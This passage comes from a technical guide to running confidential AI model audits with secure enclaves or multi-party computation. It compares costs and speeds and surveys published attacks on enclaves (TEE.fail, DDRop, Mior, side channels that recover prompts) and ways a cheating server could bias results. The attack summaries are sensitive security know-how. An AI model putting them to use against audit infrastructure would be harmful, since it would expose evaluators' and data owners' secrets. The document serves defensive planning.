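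All these running times exclude preprocessing. For the Llama models, FuseFSS needed between 69 and 160 GB of fresh keys and other random material per pass. The 7-billion-weight model needs 134 GB for a 64-token question. Generating this material takes 5.1 seconds per question, so 5,000 questions would need 671,000 GB and about 7 hours. If the servers had to receive all of it over a 24 Gbps link, the transfer would take 45 seconds per question, or 2.6 days in all. Preprocessing could therefore take longer than the audit, even with one-word answers.

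Both systems also assume a trusted dealer, which saves the servers a lot of work. Ma and colleagues tested two systems that need no dealer, BOLT and BumbleBee, and each took about five minutes for one pass through a BERT model. FuseFSS took 1.1 seconds for BERT-Base and 3 seconds for BERT-Large. BOLT and BumbleBee ran without GPUs, however, so the missing dealer explains only part of the gap. Differences like these probably also explain why Duddu and He put cryptographic inference at hundreds of seconds per token.

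Ma and colleagues treat the weights as public by default, which matters in Case A because a server can multiply its shares by public weights without sending messages. Their method also works with secret weights, but it is likely to run more slowly, and its speed-up over Sigma may be smaller. Gupta and colleagues designed Sigma to protect the weights as well as the questions, so the TRUCE figures are a better starting point for auditing a secret model.

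The fast systems offer only semi-honest security. Adding check values to catch a cheating server roughly doubles the data that the servers store and process, and also increases preprocessing. Ma and colleagues mention SHARK, a 2025 system that offers this stronger protection with similar techniques. An owner who needs this protection should ask for timings from a system that provides it, since timings from a semi-honest system would underestimate the running time.

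### How much an enclave slows a GPU

Estimates for enclaves also vary, but over a much smaller range. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a slowdown of 4% to 8% when running the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 on an H100. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found a larger slowdown on the same type of chip in Google's cloud. Schambach and colleagues measured an even larger one on an H200, a later version with more memory. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested the newer B200 and got very different results depending on the software.

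These researchers calculate their percentages in different ways. The table converts them to the extra time needed for the same amount of work.

| Test | Hardware | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 | 5–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | 18–21% |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200 | 35–74% between tokens |
| Asad and Grunseid, standard software | One B200 | 52–64% |
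| Asad and Grunseid, tuned software | One B200 | Usually about 1%, at worst 7% |
| Asad and Grunseid, tuned software | Eight B200s | About 3% |

Asad and Grunseid trace most of the slowdown on a single GPU to communication between the processor and the GPU. The GPU calculates at nearly its normal speed, but each instruction from the processor takes about 12 microseconds longer because the enclave encrypts the channel. In one test, generating the next token for a batch of eight requests took 4.5 milliseconds without protection. Each step required about 185 instructions, so the enclave added 2.3 milliseconds, or 50%. Recording the instructions in advance and sending them together removes most of this delay.

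The other large delay comes from copying each finished token back to the CPU. Normally the GPU starts on the next token during the copy, but in confidential mode it waits unless the software hands the copying to a separate worker. Larger batches also help because they spread the fixed delays over more tokens. In Schambach and colleagues' test, the extra time fell from 74% with one request at a time to 35% with 64.

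These explanations make the low figures believable, but they come from Confidential.ai employees who used their own modified software. Any such modifications used in an audit become part of the trusted computing base, so the other owner has to review them. Wang and colleagues advise reserving 15% to 25% more capacity, which seems sensible for a first estimate on one H100. They also found that the larger of their two models reached its maximum speed with fewer simultaneous requests in confidential mode, so a test under light load can understate the slowdown.

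Moving the weights onto the GPU is also slower. Asad and Grunseid measured encrypted transfers at 3.5 to 10 GB per second, compared with 52 GB per second without encryption. At the encrypted speeds, loading a 14 GB model (7 billion 16-bit weights) takes at most 4 seconds. The weights only need to be loaded once if the model fits in the GPU's memory. Attestation added about 1.2 seconds in Schambach and colleagues' test, where the verifier ran on the same machine.

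In Wang and colleagues' test, a 7-billion-weight model produced 1,239 tokens per second on a confidential H100. At that speed, the long answers in Case A (5,000 answers of 200 tokens each) would take about 13 minutes, compared with 52 days under MPC.

### Several GPUs, or none

Running a model too large for one GPU requires sending data between GPUs. On H100s, protecting that data slows the transfer. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains that NVIDIA's multi-GPU mode for H100s leaves the direct links between GPUs unencrypted to preserve performance. Owners who don't accept unencrypted links have to route the data through the CPU or combine several single-GPU machines. Chrapek and colleagues report that confidential H100 machines can exchange only 3 GB per second, compared with 40 GB per second for ordinary ones.

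Blackwell chips encrypt the direct links between GPUs, which reduces the links' speed by 10% to 18%. The effect on a whole run is usually smaller, because the GPUs spend only part of their time exchanging data. Asad and Grunseid tested MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 6 billion of its 229 billion weights for each token. With 1,024-token prompts and 2,048-token answers, the slowdown was about 3% on eight GPUs and 1.5% on four. The four GPUs produced 94% as many tokens per second as the eight, so using more GPUs than the model needs adds little speed.

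Short answers are less efficient here because reading the prompt involves heavy traffic between the GPUs, and a short answer spreads that delay over fewer tokens. With 256-token answers, eight GPUs lost 14% of their speed. They still produced 1,456 tokens per second, about as fast as the 7-billion-weight model on one H100 and enough to finish the 5,000 long answers in Case A in under 12 minutes.

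Some owners may have a processor enclave but no confidential GPU. Chrapek and colleagues found that such enclaves have less than 10% lower throughput than the same processor unprotected, but a GPU would be much faster than either. In *SpliTEE*, Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues (2026) measured part of this slowdown with two models of 3 to 4 billion weights. Running a model entirely in a processor enclave took nearly twice as long as giving the heaviest calculations to an ordinary GPU on the same machine, with noise added to hide the prompt from the GPU. Their design lets the GPU's operator see the weights and assumes that the operator computes honestly, so it could suit a developer hosting its own model but not an evaluator hosting someone else's.

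A processor enclave is still fast enough for a small model. The 7-billion-weight Llama 2 produced each token in under 200 milliseconds, so 5,000 answers of 200 tokens would take less than 56 hours one at a time, and less in batches. The 70-billion-weight version was too large for the memory attached to one processor and needed more than 200 milliseconds per token. Chrapek and colleagues also found that a confidential GPU could cost twice as much per token as a processor enclave for single requests. The enclave's cost advantage disappeared at around 128 simultaneous requests, which an evaluator with 5,000 questions could supply.

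### What Case A would cost

Suppose a machine with an H100 costs $5 an hour and the cloud company charges $0.05 for each GB sent between organisations. Real prices vary widely, but these round numbers illustrate how the cost of the TRUCE test divides between machine time and network traffic.

| | Enclave | MPC |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 1 | 2 |
| Running time | 4.6 minutes | 17.6 hours |
| Machine rental | $0.38 | $176 |
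| Data sent | 25.5 GB | 199,000 GB |
| Data charges | $1.28 | $9,950 |

Almost all of the MPC cost is for data transfer. Sending 671,000 GB of preprocessing material would add about $34,000 at the same price per GB. The owners could avoid most of these charges by placing both servers in one data center, but then the data center's operator might be able to access both. Renting more pairs of servers would shorten the running time but wouldn't reduce the cost.

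Both charges are trivial for the enclave. The actual rental would last longer than 4.6 minutes because people need time to load the assets and approve the code. Their salaries would probably cost more than the GPU.

### Case B is cheap either way

Case B needs so little arithmetic that MPC's overhead hardly matters. Suppose the lender has 2,000 applicants and the agency has ethnicity records for a million people. Each owner must encrypt every name in both files, for a total of about 2 million encryptions. At one millisecond each, a cautious assumption for a modern processor, this takes 33 minutes on one processor core, or about 2 minutes on 16 cores. If each row is 500 bytes and is sent twice, the traffic is about 1 GB, which a 1 Gbps link carries in 8 seconds.

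After matching, at most 2,000 people remain, and the servers need one multiplication per person to count the approvals in each group. For each multiplication, a server sends two masked numbers of 8 bytes, or at most 32 KB in total. We allow 20 rounds of messages for the multiplications, the check on minimum group size and the release of the result. Even with the servers on opposite sides of the Atlantic, these rounds take only 1.4 seconds.

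Matching the names takes nearly all the time. The audit would be even faster if the agency could first limit its file to residents of the lender's region, without learning who the applicants are. An enclave might finish in seconds, but a quarterly audit doesn't need to be that fast. The preprocessing is also small, requiring one multiplication triple per person and some material for the comparisons. The owners can therefore use a protocol with malicious security and no trusted dealer, even if it takes a hundred times as long as the 1.4 seconds.

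### Making an estimate

The following steps give a rough estimate before anyone uploads a secret.

1. Write down the number of questions, the tokens in a typical question and answer, and the total number of weights. For an audit like Case B, write down the size of each file and the number of multiplications and comparisons per person.
2. Time a few dozen public questions on the intended hardware without protection. Use a public model with the same architecture, or the nearest one available.
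3. For an enclave, add 25% to that time for a first estimate, then repeat the test in confidential mode with realistic batches. Time whole runs, because NVIDIA disables its detailed timing tools in this mode to prevent leaks. Restart the machine between runs as well. Asad and Grunseid once measured a 16% slowdown that fell to 2% after a clean restart.
4. For MPC, run one pass on two test servers and record the computing time, the data each server sends and the number of rounds. Put these into Ma and colleagues' formula with the speed and delay of the real link. Multiply the result by the number of questions and then by the number of tokens in each answer.
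5. Add the time to generate, send and store the preprocessing material. Check that the software keeps the weights secret and offers the type of security in the plan, and discard any timing that doesn't.
6. Multiply machine-hours and GB by their prices. If the MPC estimate comes to weeks, try one-word answers or a random sample of the questions before giving up on it. A sample of 500 takes a tenth of the time, and for a model that answers 78% safely it gives a score with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

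## Judging whether an enclave can be trusted

An enclave can finish Case A in minutes, so the main question is whether the owners trust its protection. Attestation reduces the number of organisations an owner has to trust, but some always remain. The table lists those that remained in the 2026 test of Google's Gemini model.

| Whom the owner relies on | What they must do | In the Gemini test |
|---|---|---|
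| Chip makers | Build hardware and closed firmware without serious flaws | Intel, NVIDIA |
| Holders of the signing keys | Certify only genuine chips and keep the keys secret | Intel, NVIDIA |
| Attestation service | Sign and check reports honestly | Google |
| Authors of the measured software | Write code that doesn't leak the data | OpenMined, Google, NVIDIA |
| Anyone who can touch the machine | Leave the hardware alone | Google |

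The signing keys are the hardest part to check from outside, because the manufacturers create them and customers can't see how well they are guarded. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) points out that anyone who holds a chip's key, or can certify a new one, can produce a valid report for any software without having the chip. Gloria Z wrote the post as a technical governance fellow at MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI.

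Trask and colleagues argue that closed firmware is a smaller worry if every customer gets the same version, which depends on the chip rejecting any other version. A timeline of enclave flaws on the security blog Unmitigated Risk lists a weakness that Google found in how AMD chips checked microcode signatures. An attacker could use it to load malicious microcode on a single machine.

### Whether two companies would have to collude

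Trask and colleagues argue that, unless a key leaks, the cloud operator and the chip maker would have to collude to break an enclave's guarantees. This is reassuring for a hospital that rents an enclave, since neither the cloud operator nor the chip maker has much to gain from the hospital's records.

In the Gemini test, though, the cloud operator was also the company AVERI wanted to hide its questions from. Because Google vouched for the attestation report through its own services, it could in principle have given AVERI a false one without Intel's help. Nothing suggests that it did, but the collusion argument doesn't rule it out.

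The argument would be weaker still if a developer tested its model on chips it had designed. Google makes its own AI chips, TPUs, and Gloria Z notes that Google's private AI design includes enclave support for them. In a test on TPUs, Google could be the model's owner, the cloud operator and the maker of the AI chip. The evaluator would then have to trust one company in all three roles, instead of trusting separate companies not to collude.

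Even an independent operator usually supplies some of the software inside the enclave. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, explains that cloud companies often add the firmware that starts a virtual machine and a component that records later measurements. Customers often can't inspect or replace either. ANSSI concludes that nobody can currently verify the full chain of software in a confidential virtual machine on the commercial cloud services it considered.

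The argument also depends on an operator being unable to break the enclave alone. Researchers have broken enclaves on their own many times, sometimes with cheap equipment and sometimes with only software.

### Attacks that need access to the machine

Trask and colleagues were already claiming too much when they wrote that a cloud provider couldn't recover an enclave's data even by physically inspecting the memory. In autumn 2025, three groups of results showed what an attacker can do with an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a server's processor and its memory.

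The first two attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on servers with older DDR4 memory. WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue, extracted an attestation key from Intel's older SGX enclaves. Battering RAM affected both SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP, using a device that cost $50, according to The Hacker News (2025). KU Leuven (2025), where some of the Battering RAM researchers work, warned that maintenance staff or a government agency could carry out the attack without leaving a trace.

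On 22 October, the test-equipment maker Keysight (2025) noted that the DDR4 attacks did not directly apply to newer DDR5 memory or to Intel's TDX. Six days later, AMD published its response to TEE.fail, an attack that works on both. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that they built their equipment for under $1,000, though earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. They took attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines.

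TEE.fail only observes memory traffic, but *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes an attack that also interferes with it. The attack uses a device with $159 of parts that someone can install in minutes. After that single visit, the attacker can do everything else through software.

DDRop lets the host of an Intel TDX machine read the memory of another customer's virtual machine, though De Meulemeester and colleagues showed this only in TDX's default memory mode. It also lets the host start its own malicious virtual machine and give it the measurement of trusted software, and TDX's stronger memory mode doesn't prevent that. In Case A, a dishonest developer could present such a machine as the agreed enclave, and the evaluator would upload its questions straight to the developer.

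### Attacks that need only the host's software

The company operating a server controls its hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines. Enclaves are supposed to withstand a hostile hypervisor, so these attacks defeat a protection that manufacturers do claim to provide.

Several flaws in AMD's enclaves became public in 2026. In January, The Hacker News (2026) reported on StackWarp, a flaw in AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5 that lets a host run its own code inside a protected virtual machine. In April, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, which, according to Tom's Hardware, gives a host full access to protected memory with a 100% success rate. AMD fixed it, and some of the same researchers then found a separate flaw, Mior, with similar effects.

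The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that Mior's memory attack worked in all 1,000 attempts. The researchers tested it on one current AMD chip and think two older generations may also be affected. The attack needs a device such as a graphics card, which a host running AI models would have anyway. Skyfall, disclosed the same week by a team from ETH Zurich and Google, recovered a disk-encryption key from a virtual machine. The team had altered the machine to make the key easier to catch, but says a real attacker could succeed without doing so.

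Intel's enclaves have also been attacked. The Unmitigated Risk timeline lists two attacks on TDX from 2024, Heckler and TDXdown. It also lists HyperTheft, an attack from the same year that extracted a model's weights, which the developer wants to protect in Case A.

The table covers the attacks that bear most directly on a current audit.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gets | Manufacturer's response |
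|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Physical access to a server with DDR4 memory | Protected data on Intel SGX; false attestation on AMD | Security advisories from Intel and AMD |
| WireTap (2025) | Physical access to a server with DDR4 memory | An Intel SGX attestation key | Intel: out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical access and control of the host's software | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from an AMD virtual machine | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
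| Fabricked (2026) | Control of the host's software | Full access to memory and false attestation on AMD | Fix released |
| DDRop (2026) | One brief visit and control of the host's software | Memory contents and false attestation on Intel TDX; interference with AMD virtual machines | Both companies had advance notice |
| Mior (2026) | Control of the hypervisor and start-up firmware, and an attached device | Full access to memory and false attestation on AMD | Firmware dated August; planned delivery to server makers in December |
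| Skyfall (2026) | Control of the hypervisor | Fragments of protected data, including keys, on AMD | Microcode dated August; planned delivery to server makers in November |

Researchers demonstrated all of these attacks in laboratories and warned the manufacturers. The demonstrations are not evidence that anyone has attacked a real audit, but they show that an operator with enough skill and motive could have attacked fully updated machines without the chip maker's help.

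### What one leaked key can do

An attestation key stolen from one server can be used to sign false reports about another. Suppose a dishonest developer buys an Intel machine, extracts its key in a workshop and throws the machine away. The developer can then run Case A on an unprotected server and sign a report that the agreed software is running in an enclave. The evaluator would find a valid certificate, its own nonce, a recent firmware version and the right measurements, because the developer can write whatever it likes in the report.

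A leaked key damages every audit that accepts it. The evaluator's software normally accepts reports from any chip with a valid Intel certificate, so it would also accept a forged report signed with the stolen key. Intel can revoke the key, but only after learning of the theft. Revocation also casts doubt on earlier results signed with that key, because forged reports look the same as genuine ones.

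The damage from a forged report differs among the three audits. In Cases A and B, it tricks an owner into sending private data to an unprotected machine. In Case C, the developer already owns the logs and gains nothing by reading them, but it could run a program that always answers "no" and present the answer as the output of the agreed check.

The same attack works on GPUs. Chuang and colleagues forged the processor's report and presented a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own, without breaking NVIDIA's chip or stealing its keys. Two applications accepted this combination while their workloads ran without any enclave protection. An evaluator therefore can't treat the GPU report as an independent safeguard, because that report relies on the processor's software to connect it to a particular machine.

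Mior and DDRop instead make a genuine chip sign a false measurement, so no key leaks and there may be nothing to revoke. The remedy is to fix the chip's firmware, where possible, or keep the attacker away from the machine.

Even a genuine attestation report may not show where the data is going. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led research on seven ways of tying a report to an encrypted connection, and none prevented an attacker from diverting the connection to a compromised machine, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The problem affected real products, including the system that runs AI features on private WhatsApp messages. A data owner still needs to check that the connection uses the key in the report, but should also ask whether the software's developers have tested their protocol against this attack.

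### Why manufacturers exclude physical attacks

In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no fix for TEE.fail because SEV-SNP was never meant to stop physical attacks. Intel takes the same position.

Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel weakened the memory encryption in its server enclaves so that they could protect more memory. Its earlier enclaves for personal computers had stronger encryption but could protect only 512 MB, too little for even a small language model. The server version covers up to 1 TB. Server enclaves also don't guarantee freshness, which means the processor can verify that a piece of memory is properly encrypted, but not that it is the latest version.

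Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update could change the encryption hardware. Existing servers will therefore stay vulnerable to this kind of attack as long as they are in use.

The manufacturers also assume that data centers have guards, cameras and locked cages. That assumption is reasonable if the danger is a hacker or a curious system administrator, but much less so if it is the company that employs the guards. Customers can easily miss this distinction. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, an entry in the research institute's guide to AI security, repeats a company's description of enclaves as "tamper-proof against physical access", which the manufacturers do not promise. The entry is a useful list of products, but it doesn't cover the record of attacks and shouldn't reassure an owner about physical access.

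### What a host can learn from patterns

A host can sometimes learn a secret without decrypting anything. It can see how long a program runs and which parts of memory the program uses, and both may depend on the private data. Security researchers call such leaks side channels.

Language models have a particularly revealing pattern of memory access. Before a model reads a question, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens by looking up pieces of words in large tables, which stay in the same place in memory while the model is running. A host that has worked out where each entry is can follow the lookups and reconstruct the text, even though the tables and the question are encrypted. *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called TDXRay that did this on Intel TDX and recovered prompts with over 90% similarity to the originals.

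For Case A, this is close to the worst possible leak, because the prompts are the evaluator's secret questions. The attack requires control of the host but no physical access to the hardware. In *TDXRay*, AMD responds that such side channels are already known and outside what its enclaves promise to prevent. It advises programmers to write code whose timing doesn't depend on secret data.

The standard defense is oblivious RAM, which shuffles data and adds dummy lookups so that the host can't learn anything about the text from the lookup pattern. Lee and colleagues found that a well-tuned version made the tokenizer 19.3 times slower and increased the wait for the first word of an answer 3.1-fold on average. Moving the tokenizer to the GPU, where the host can't see the lookups, made it more than 600 times slower.

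Their own system, OTRO, relies on the tokenizer's tables never changing during a run. It keeps several copies of each table, each shuffled differently, so lookups can continue on the other copies while one is reshuffled. It also splits long prompts into chunks, so the tokenizer can work on one chunk while the GPU processes the previous one. On a TDX machine with an H100, the same combination as in the Gemini test, three of the four models tested began answering prompts of realistic length as quickly as without protection. The main drawbacks are the extra memory for the copies and more complicated software for the owners to review.

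OTRO still reveals the length of each prompt, which the evaluator can disguise by padding questions to a few standard lengths. It protects only the tokenizer and the step that turns the model's output back into text. Other programs could still leak information through their lookups, such as a marking program that searches answers for certain words or a program in Case B that looks up each applicant in the agency's file.

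An audit can tolerate a slower defense better than a chatbot can. If the first word normally takes 0.2 seconds, a defense that makes it take 3.1 times as long adds 0.42 seconds per question, or 35 minutes over 5,000 questions. If the developer shares the tokenizer, the evaluator could also tokenize its questions on its own computer before uploading them. That would keep the question text away from the vulnerable step, though the model's answers would still need protection.

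### What ANSSI and the MIRI fellow conclude

ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, says that confidential computing, the industry's name for enclave technology, is "not secure enough" against a hostile administrator who makes targeted, active attacks. It recommends enclaves as an extra layer of defense because they make many attacks harder. However, it advises customers who distrust their cloud provider not to rely on enclaves, and to switch to a provider they trust or use dedicated hardware in a physically controlled place.

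ANSSI also found no certification to rely on. Common Criteria, the international scheme for evaluating security products, had no standard profile for enclaves that run software remotely. ANSSI published its paper on 1 October 2025, before TEE.fail and all the 2026 attacks, which mostly strengthen its case.

ANSSI's advice is for a single customer that can move sensitive work to its own hardware, so it needs some adapting for a joint audit. In Case A, the evaluator distrusts the developer's hardware, and the developer would distrust the evaluator's just as much. The closest equivalent is a dedicated machine that a third organisation guards for both of them.

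Gloria Z is more hopeful, despite considering a harder problem. The post is about whether enclaves could help verify an international AI treaty, where the cheater might be a government with physical access to the machines and influence over the chip makers. Gloria Z thinks today's enclaves are too vulnerable for that purpose, but that most of the flaws could be fixed through years of testing and more open designs. The main concern is that outsiders can't inspect how manufacturers design and make the chips. Open chip designs such as OpenTitan would help, but Gloria Z finds no settled answer to the problem of trusting whoever creates the keys.

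The two assessments are compatible because ANSSI is judging what customers can buy now, while Gloria Z is judging what the technology might become. ANSSI's is the better guide for someone who has to run an audit next month.

### How far the defenses go

**Patching.** Manufacturers fix attacks that need only software, but the fixes take time to reach servers. AMD's firmware for Mior is dated 12 August 2026. The attack became public in November, and AMD planned to give server makers the complete update in December. Server makers then have to pass it on to the companies that run the servers, so a host could be vulnerable to a published attack for weeks through no fault of its own.

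Requiring a minimum firmware version defends well against Mior and Skyfall once fixes are available. It does little against TEE.fail, which has no fix, and it doesn't help if someone has forged the whole attestation report with a stolen key.

Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only specific chips that the owner knows are in a secure location, so that a key stolen from any other machine would be useless. Some services have also started to check that a chip belongs to a recognized cloud data center. That check excludes a hobbyist's home server, but it wouldn't have helped AVERI against Google, whose chips were in a recognized data center.

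**A neutral third party could host the server under guard.** An attacker would then have to persuade or infiltrate a third organisation. Both owners could inspect the server, record the identity of its chips and seal the case before the test. Guards and cameras also help against DDRop, which needs only one short visit, but they have to cover the time before the audit too. De Meulemeester and colleagues warn that someone could add the device during delivery, and that a government could compel access. A drawback for the developer is that its encrypted weights have to leave its data center.

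**Short-lived secrets.** A leak does less harm if the secret soon loses its value. An evaluator could write questions for a single test and publish them afterward. Model weights stay valuable for longer, at least until the developer releases something much better. The ethnicity records in Case B can remain sensitive for a lifetime, so this defense doesn't help there.

ANSSI also tells users to plan how they would notice a breach. In Case A, the evaluator could divide its questions at random into two sets and use only one. If the developer's next model does much better on the used set than on the unused one, the used questions have probably leaked. The risk of being caught gives the developer a reason not to cheat, though detecting a leak can't undo the damage.

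### Questions to settle before using an enclave

1. **Who has physical access to the machine, and would that organisation benefit from the secret?** If the host is the other party to the audit, an enclave is not enough for an owner who suspects deliberate cheating by a capable company. In that case, move the test to a neutral host or choose another method.
2. **How many independent organisations would have to cheat?** Fill in the table at the start of this section with real names. If one name appears beside the operating system, the attestation service and the physical machine, the answer may be one.
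3. **Can each owner verify the report's signature and measurements without the host's help?** If not, the host is vouching for itself.
4. **Which published attacks work on this exact chip?** For each one that has a fix, the report should show a version that includes it. If the fix isn't available yet, wait or use a different chip. For each one that has no fix, the owner has to rely on physical security.
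5. **Do the owners know which chip they are using?** A report from any genuine chip is weaker evidence than a report from one that both sides have identified in advance, especially if the audit's result has to convince outsiders.
6. **Could the program's timing or memory use reveal the secret?** For a language model, ask how the software protects the tokenizer. If it doesn't, assume that a hostile host can read the questions.
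7. **What would a leak cost, and for how long?** An evaluator who can replace its questions for $20,000 can accept more risk than a developer whose weights cost tens of millions, or an agency holding records on a million people.

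## Judging whether the computing parties can be trusted

MPC spares the owners from having to trust a chip, but they still need to trust that the computing parties won't pool their shares. In Case B, a university and an accounting firm each hold one share of every loan decision. If the university has 37 and the firm has 65, either could email its share to the other, which would then know that the applicant got the loan.

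Every protocol has a threshold, the largest number of parties that can pool their shares and still learn nothing. With two servers, the threshold is one. Many three-server protocols also have a threshold of one, so any two of the three can recover everything.

### When each owner runs a server

The owners can avoid this problem by running the servers themselves. If the developer and the evaluator in Case A each run one server, neither has to trust anyone else with its input, because colluding would mean giving away its own secret.

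This arrangement also removes the side-channel risk that an enclave faces from the party running it. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, what a dishonest party does to its own server doesn't matter, because the protocol is designed for the worst that party could do there. Each owner still has to protect its own server from hackers and from leaks through timing or memory use.

However, the arrangement puts the developer in charge of half the computation. The developer in Case A has a motive to improve its score, so the evaluator shouldn't assume that the developer's server will follow the protocol. The TRUCE trial made that assumption. It is more plausible when a university with no stake in the result runs the server, but then the owners have to worry about collusion.

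### Choosing outside servers

Collusion between outside servers leaves no trace in the protocol, because the messages and the result are the same whether or not the servers later compare their shares. If they keep copies, they can do this years afterward. Contracts and penalties help only if somebody discovers the collusion, so the choice of parties matters more.

Suppose each server has a 2% chance of giving up its shares, whether through dishonesty, a break-in or a court order, and that these events are independent. With two servers, the chance that both do so is 0.02², or 0.04%. With three servers of which any two are enough, it is

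3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.12%

Adding a third server can therefore make the secret less safe, although the audit can then continue if one server is lost. If an attacker needs all three shares, the chance that the secret is exposed falls to 0.0008%, but any one server can halt the audit. The 2% is invented, and the calculation is invalid if the servers aren't independent. The table describes three servers that look separate on paper.

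| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | University | Accounting firm | Charity |
| Main source of money | Government | Clients, including the lender | Donations |
| Country | Spain | Spain | Ireland |
| Cloud company | A | B | A |
| Administrator | IT contractor X | IT contractor X | IT contractor X |
| MPC software | Supplier Y | Supplier Y | Supplier Y |

Contractor X has the administrator's password for all three machines, so one of its employees could copy every share. That puts the risk back at 2%, whatever protocol the servers run. To check a proposed group, the owners can count how many servers each organisation or country in the table controls or could compel access to. Any that can reach more servers than the threshold can break the secrecy alone. If any two shares are enough, this group also fails because a Spanish court could order two of the organisations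 to hand over their shares, and because cloud company A hosts at least two of the servers.

The accounting firm earns fees from the lender, so it might want to please the lender. The software is the hardest entry to fix because all the servers usually have to run compatible programs. A malicious update from supplier Y could send every share to the same place. Each party should build a fixed version from reviewed source code and turn off automatic updates.

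Real projects don't always pass such a check. The four institutions in Meta's survey system had separate owners, but all were in the United States, and one of them, Oasis Labs, had helped design the system. That may be acceptable for noisy totals about Instagram users, but it would offer weak protection to someone who fears a US court order.

### What a cheating party can do

Under a semi-honest protocol, cheating can be simple. Suppose the servers in Case A hold shares of a score of 3,900 out of 5,000. Before the final step, the developer's server adds 500 to its share. The evaluator combines the shares, gets 4,400 and reports a score of 88% instead of 78%.

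A cheating server can also steal data. In the Beaver multiplication for applicant 1, the servers reveal d, which is the loan decision x minus a random number a, and then calculate c + db + ea + de. If Server 1 secretly adds 50 to its share of d, the result grows by 50 × (b + e). Since b + e equals y, the applicant's group, the count of approvals in group 1 rises by 50 if this person belongs to group 1 and is unchanged otherwise. An accomplice who sees the count learns the person's ethnicity. The auditor would notice 52 approvals among three people, but too late to prevent the leak.

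The lender could also tamper with the matching step, in which it re-encrypts the names in the agency's rows and forwards them to the servers with each person's encrypted group. It can't read the groups, but it could shuffle them separately from the names. The shuffle would assign people to groups at random and shrink the measured gap to almost nothing. To prevent this, each owner has to prove that it processed the other's rows without altering them, but ordinary matching software often omits such a proof.

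### How check values expose cheating

Cryptographers call the check value in a malicious protocol a message authentication code (MAC), and the secret number used to compute it the key. The servers hold only shares of the key. If the key is 29 and the product for applicant 1 is 1, the check value is 29 × 1 = 29. The servers hold 50 and 80 as shares of the key, and 11 and 18 as shares of the check value. Each pair adds up to 29 modulo 101.

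After the servers reveal the product, each multiplies it by its share of the key and subtracts the answer from its share of the check value. The two results should add up to zero.

| Revealed product | Server 1: 11 − 50 × product | Server 2: 18 − 80 × product | Sum modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (honest) | 62 | 39 | 0 |
| 2 (altered by Server 1) | 12 | 60 | 72 |

To hide the change, Server 1 would have to add 29 to its result, but it doesn't know the key. Each server must also commit to its number before seeing the other's, so Server 1 can't choose whatever makes the sum zero. A guess succeeds once in 101 attempts here, and about once in 18 quintillion with a 64-bit key. The servers run the check on every value they have revealed, including the d's, before they send anything to the auditor. This check would stop both the inflated score and the theft of the applicant's ethnicity.

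If the check fails, the honest server aborts and nobody gets an answer. With two servers, the honest one knows the other cheated, but with three or more, the basic check shows only that some server did, so a cheating server could repeatedly ruin runs without being identified. Some protocols can identify the cheating server, but they add overhead.

### What malicious security costs

The delay added by malicious security depends heavily on the computation. *Pika* (Wagh, 2022) uses three rounds of messages for functions such as division and exponentiation with semi-honest security, and four with malicious security. If the number of rounds rose by the same third for every step of a language model, the time spent waiting for messages between London and New York during one pass through the smaller Llama 2 would rise from three and a half minutes to nearly five.

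*SHARK* (Gupta, Chandran and colleagues, 2025) adapts function secret sharing, the technique behind Sigma, to withstand a cheating server when two servers run a neural network. *LightShark* (Zeng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) calls SHARK the state of the art for this task. LightShark itself adapts Grotto, a semi-honest design whose comparison keys are half the usual size, to the malicious setting. Smaller keys would matter in Case A, where preprocessing already requires more than 100 GB per question.

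Doubling the TRUCE figures gives a rough estimate for Case A of 35 hours and about $20,000 in data charges, excluding preprocessing. The actual time and charges could be higher, since comparisons may more than double.

Database queries are also difficult to run with malicious security. Communications of the ACM describes Senate, a system for such queries that is up to 145 times faster than earlier protocols but can still handle only tens of thousands of rows. Case B stays well within that limit because matching leaves only about 2,000 people for the main protocol.

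### Stopping after seeing the result

Check values can't force a party to send its last message. Cleve's 1986 proof shows why with two people who try to toss a fair coin by exchanging messages. Each needs a fallback answer in case the other goes silent. The two fallbacks are unrelated before the first message, so they agree half the time, but after the last message they always agree. If the protocol has r rounds, the probability that they agree must jump at some point by an amount on the order of 1/r. A party that stops at the right moment can use this jump to bias the other's coin toward heads or tails, and adding rounds reduces the advantage without removing it.

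The proof doesn't cover every computation. In 2008, Dov Gordon and colleagues showed that two parties can compute some functions fairly, including the millionaires' comparison when there are only a few possible amounts. Practical protocols rarely use these methods, so the party that receives its final message first can usually learn the answer and quit before the other party gets it.

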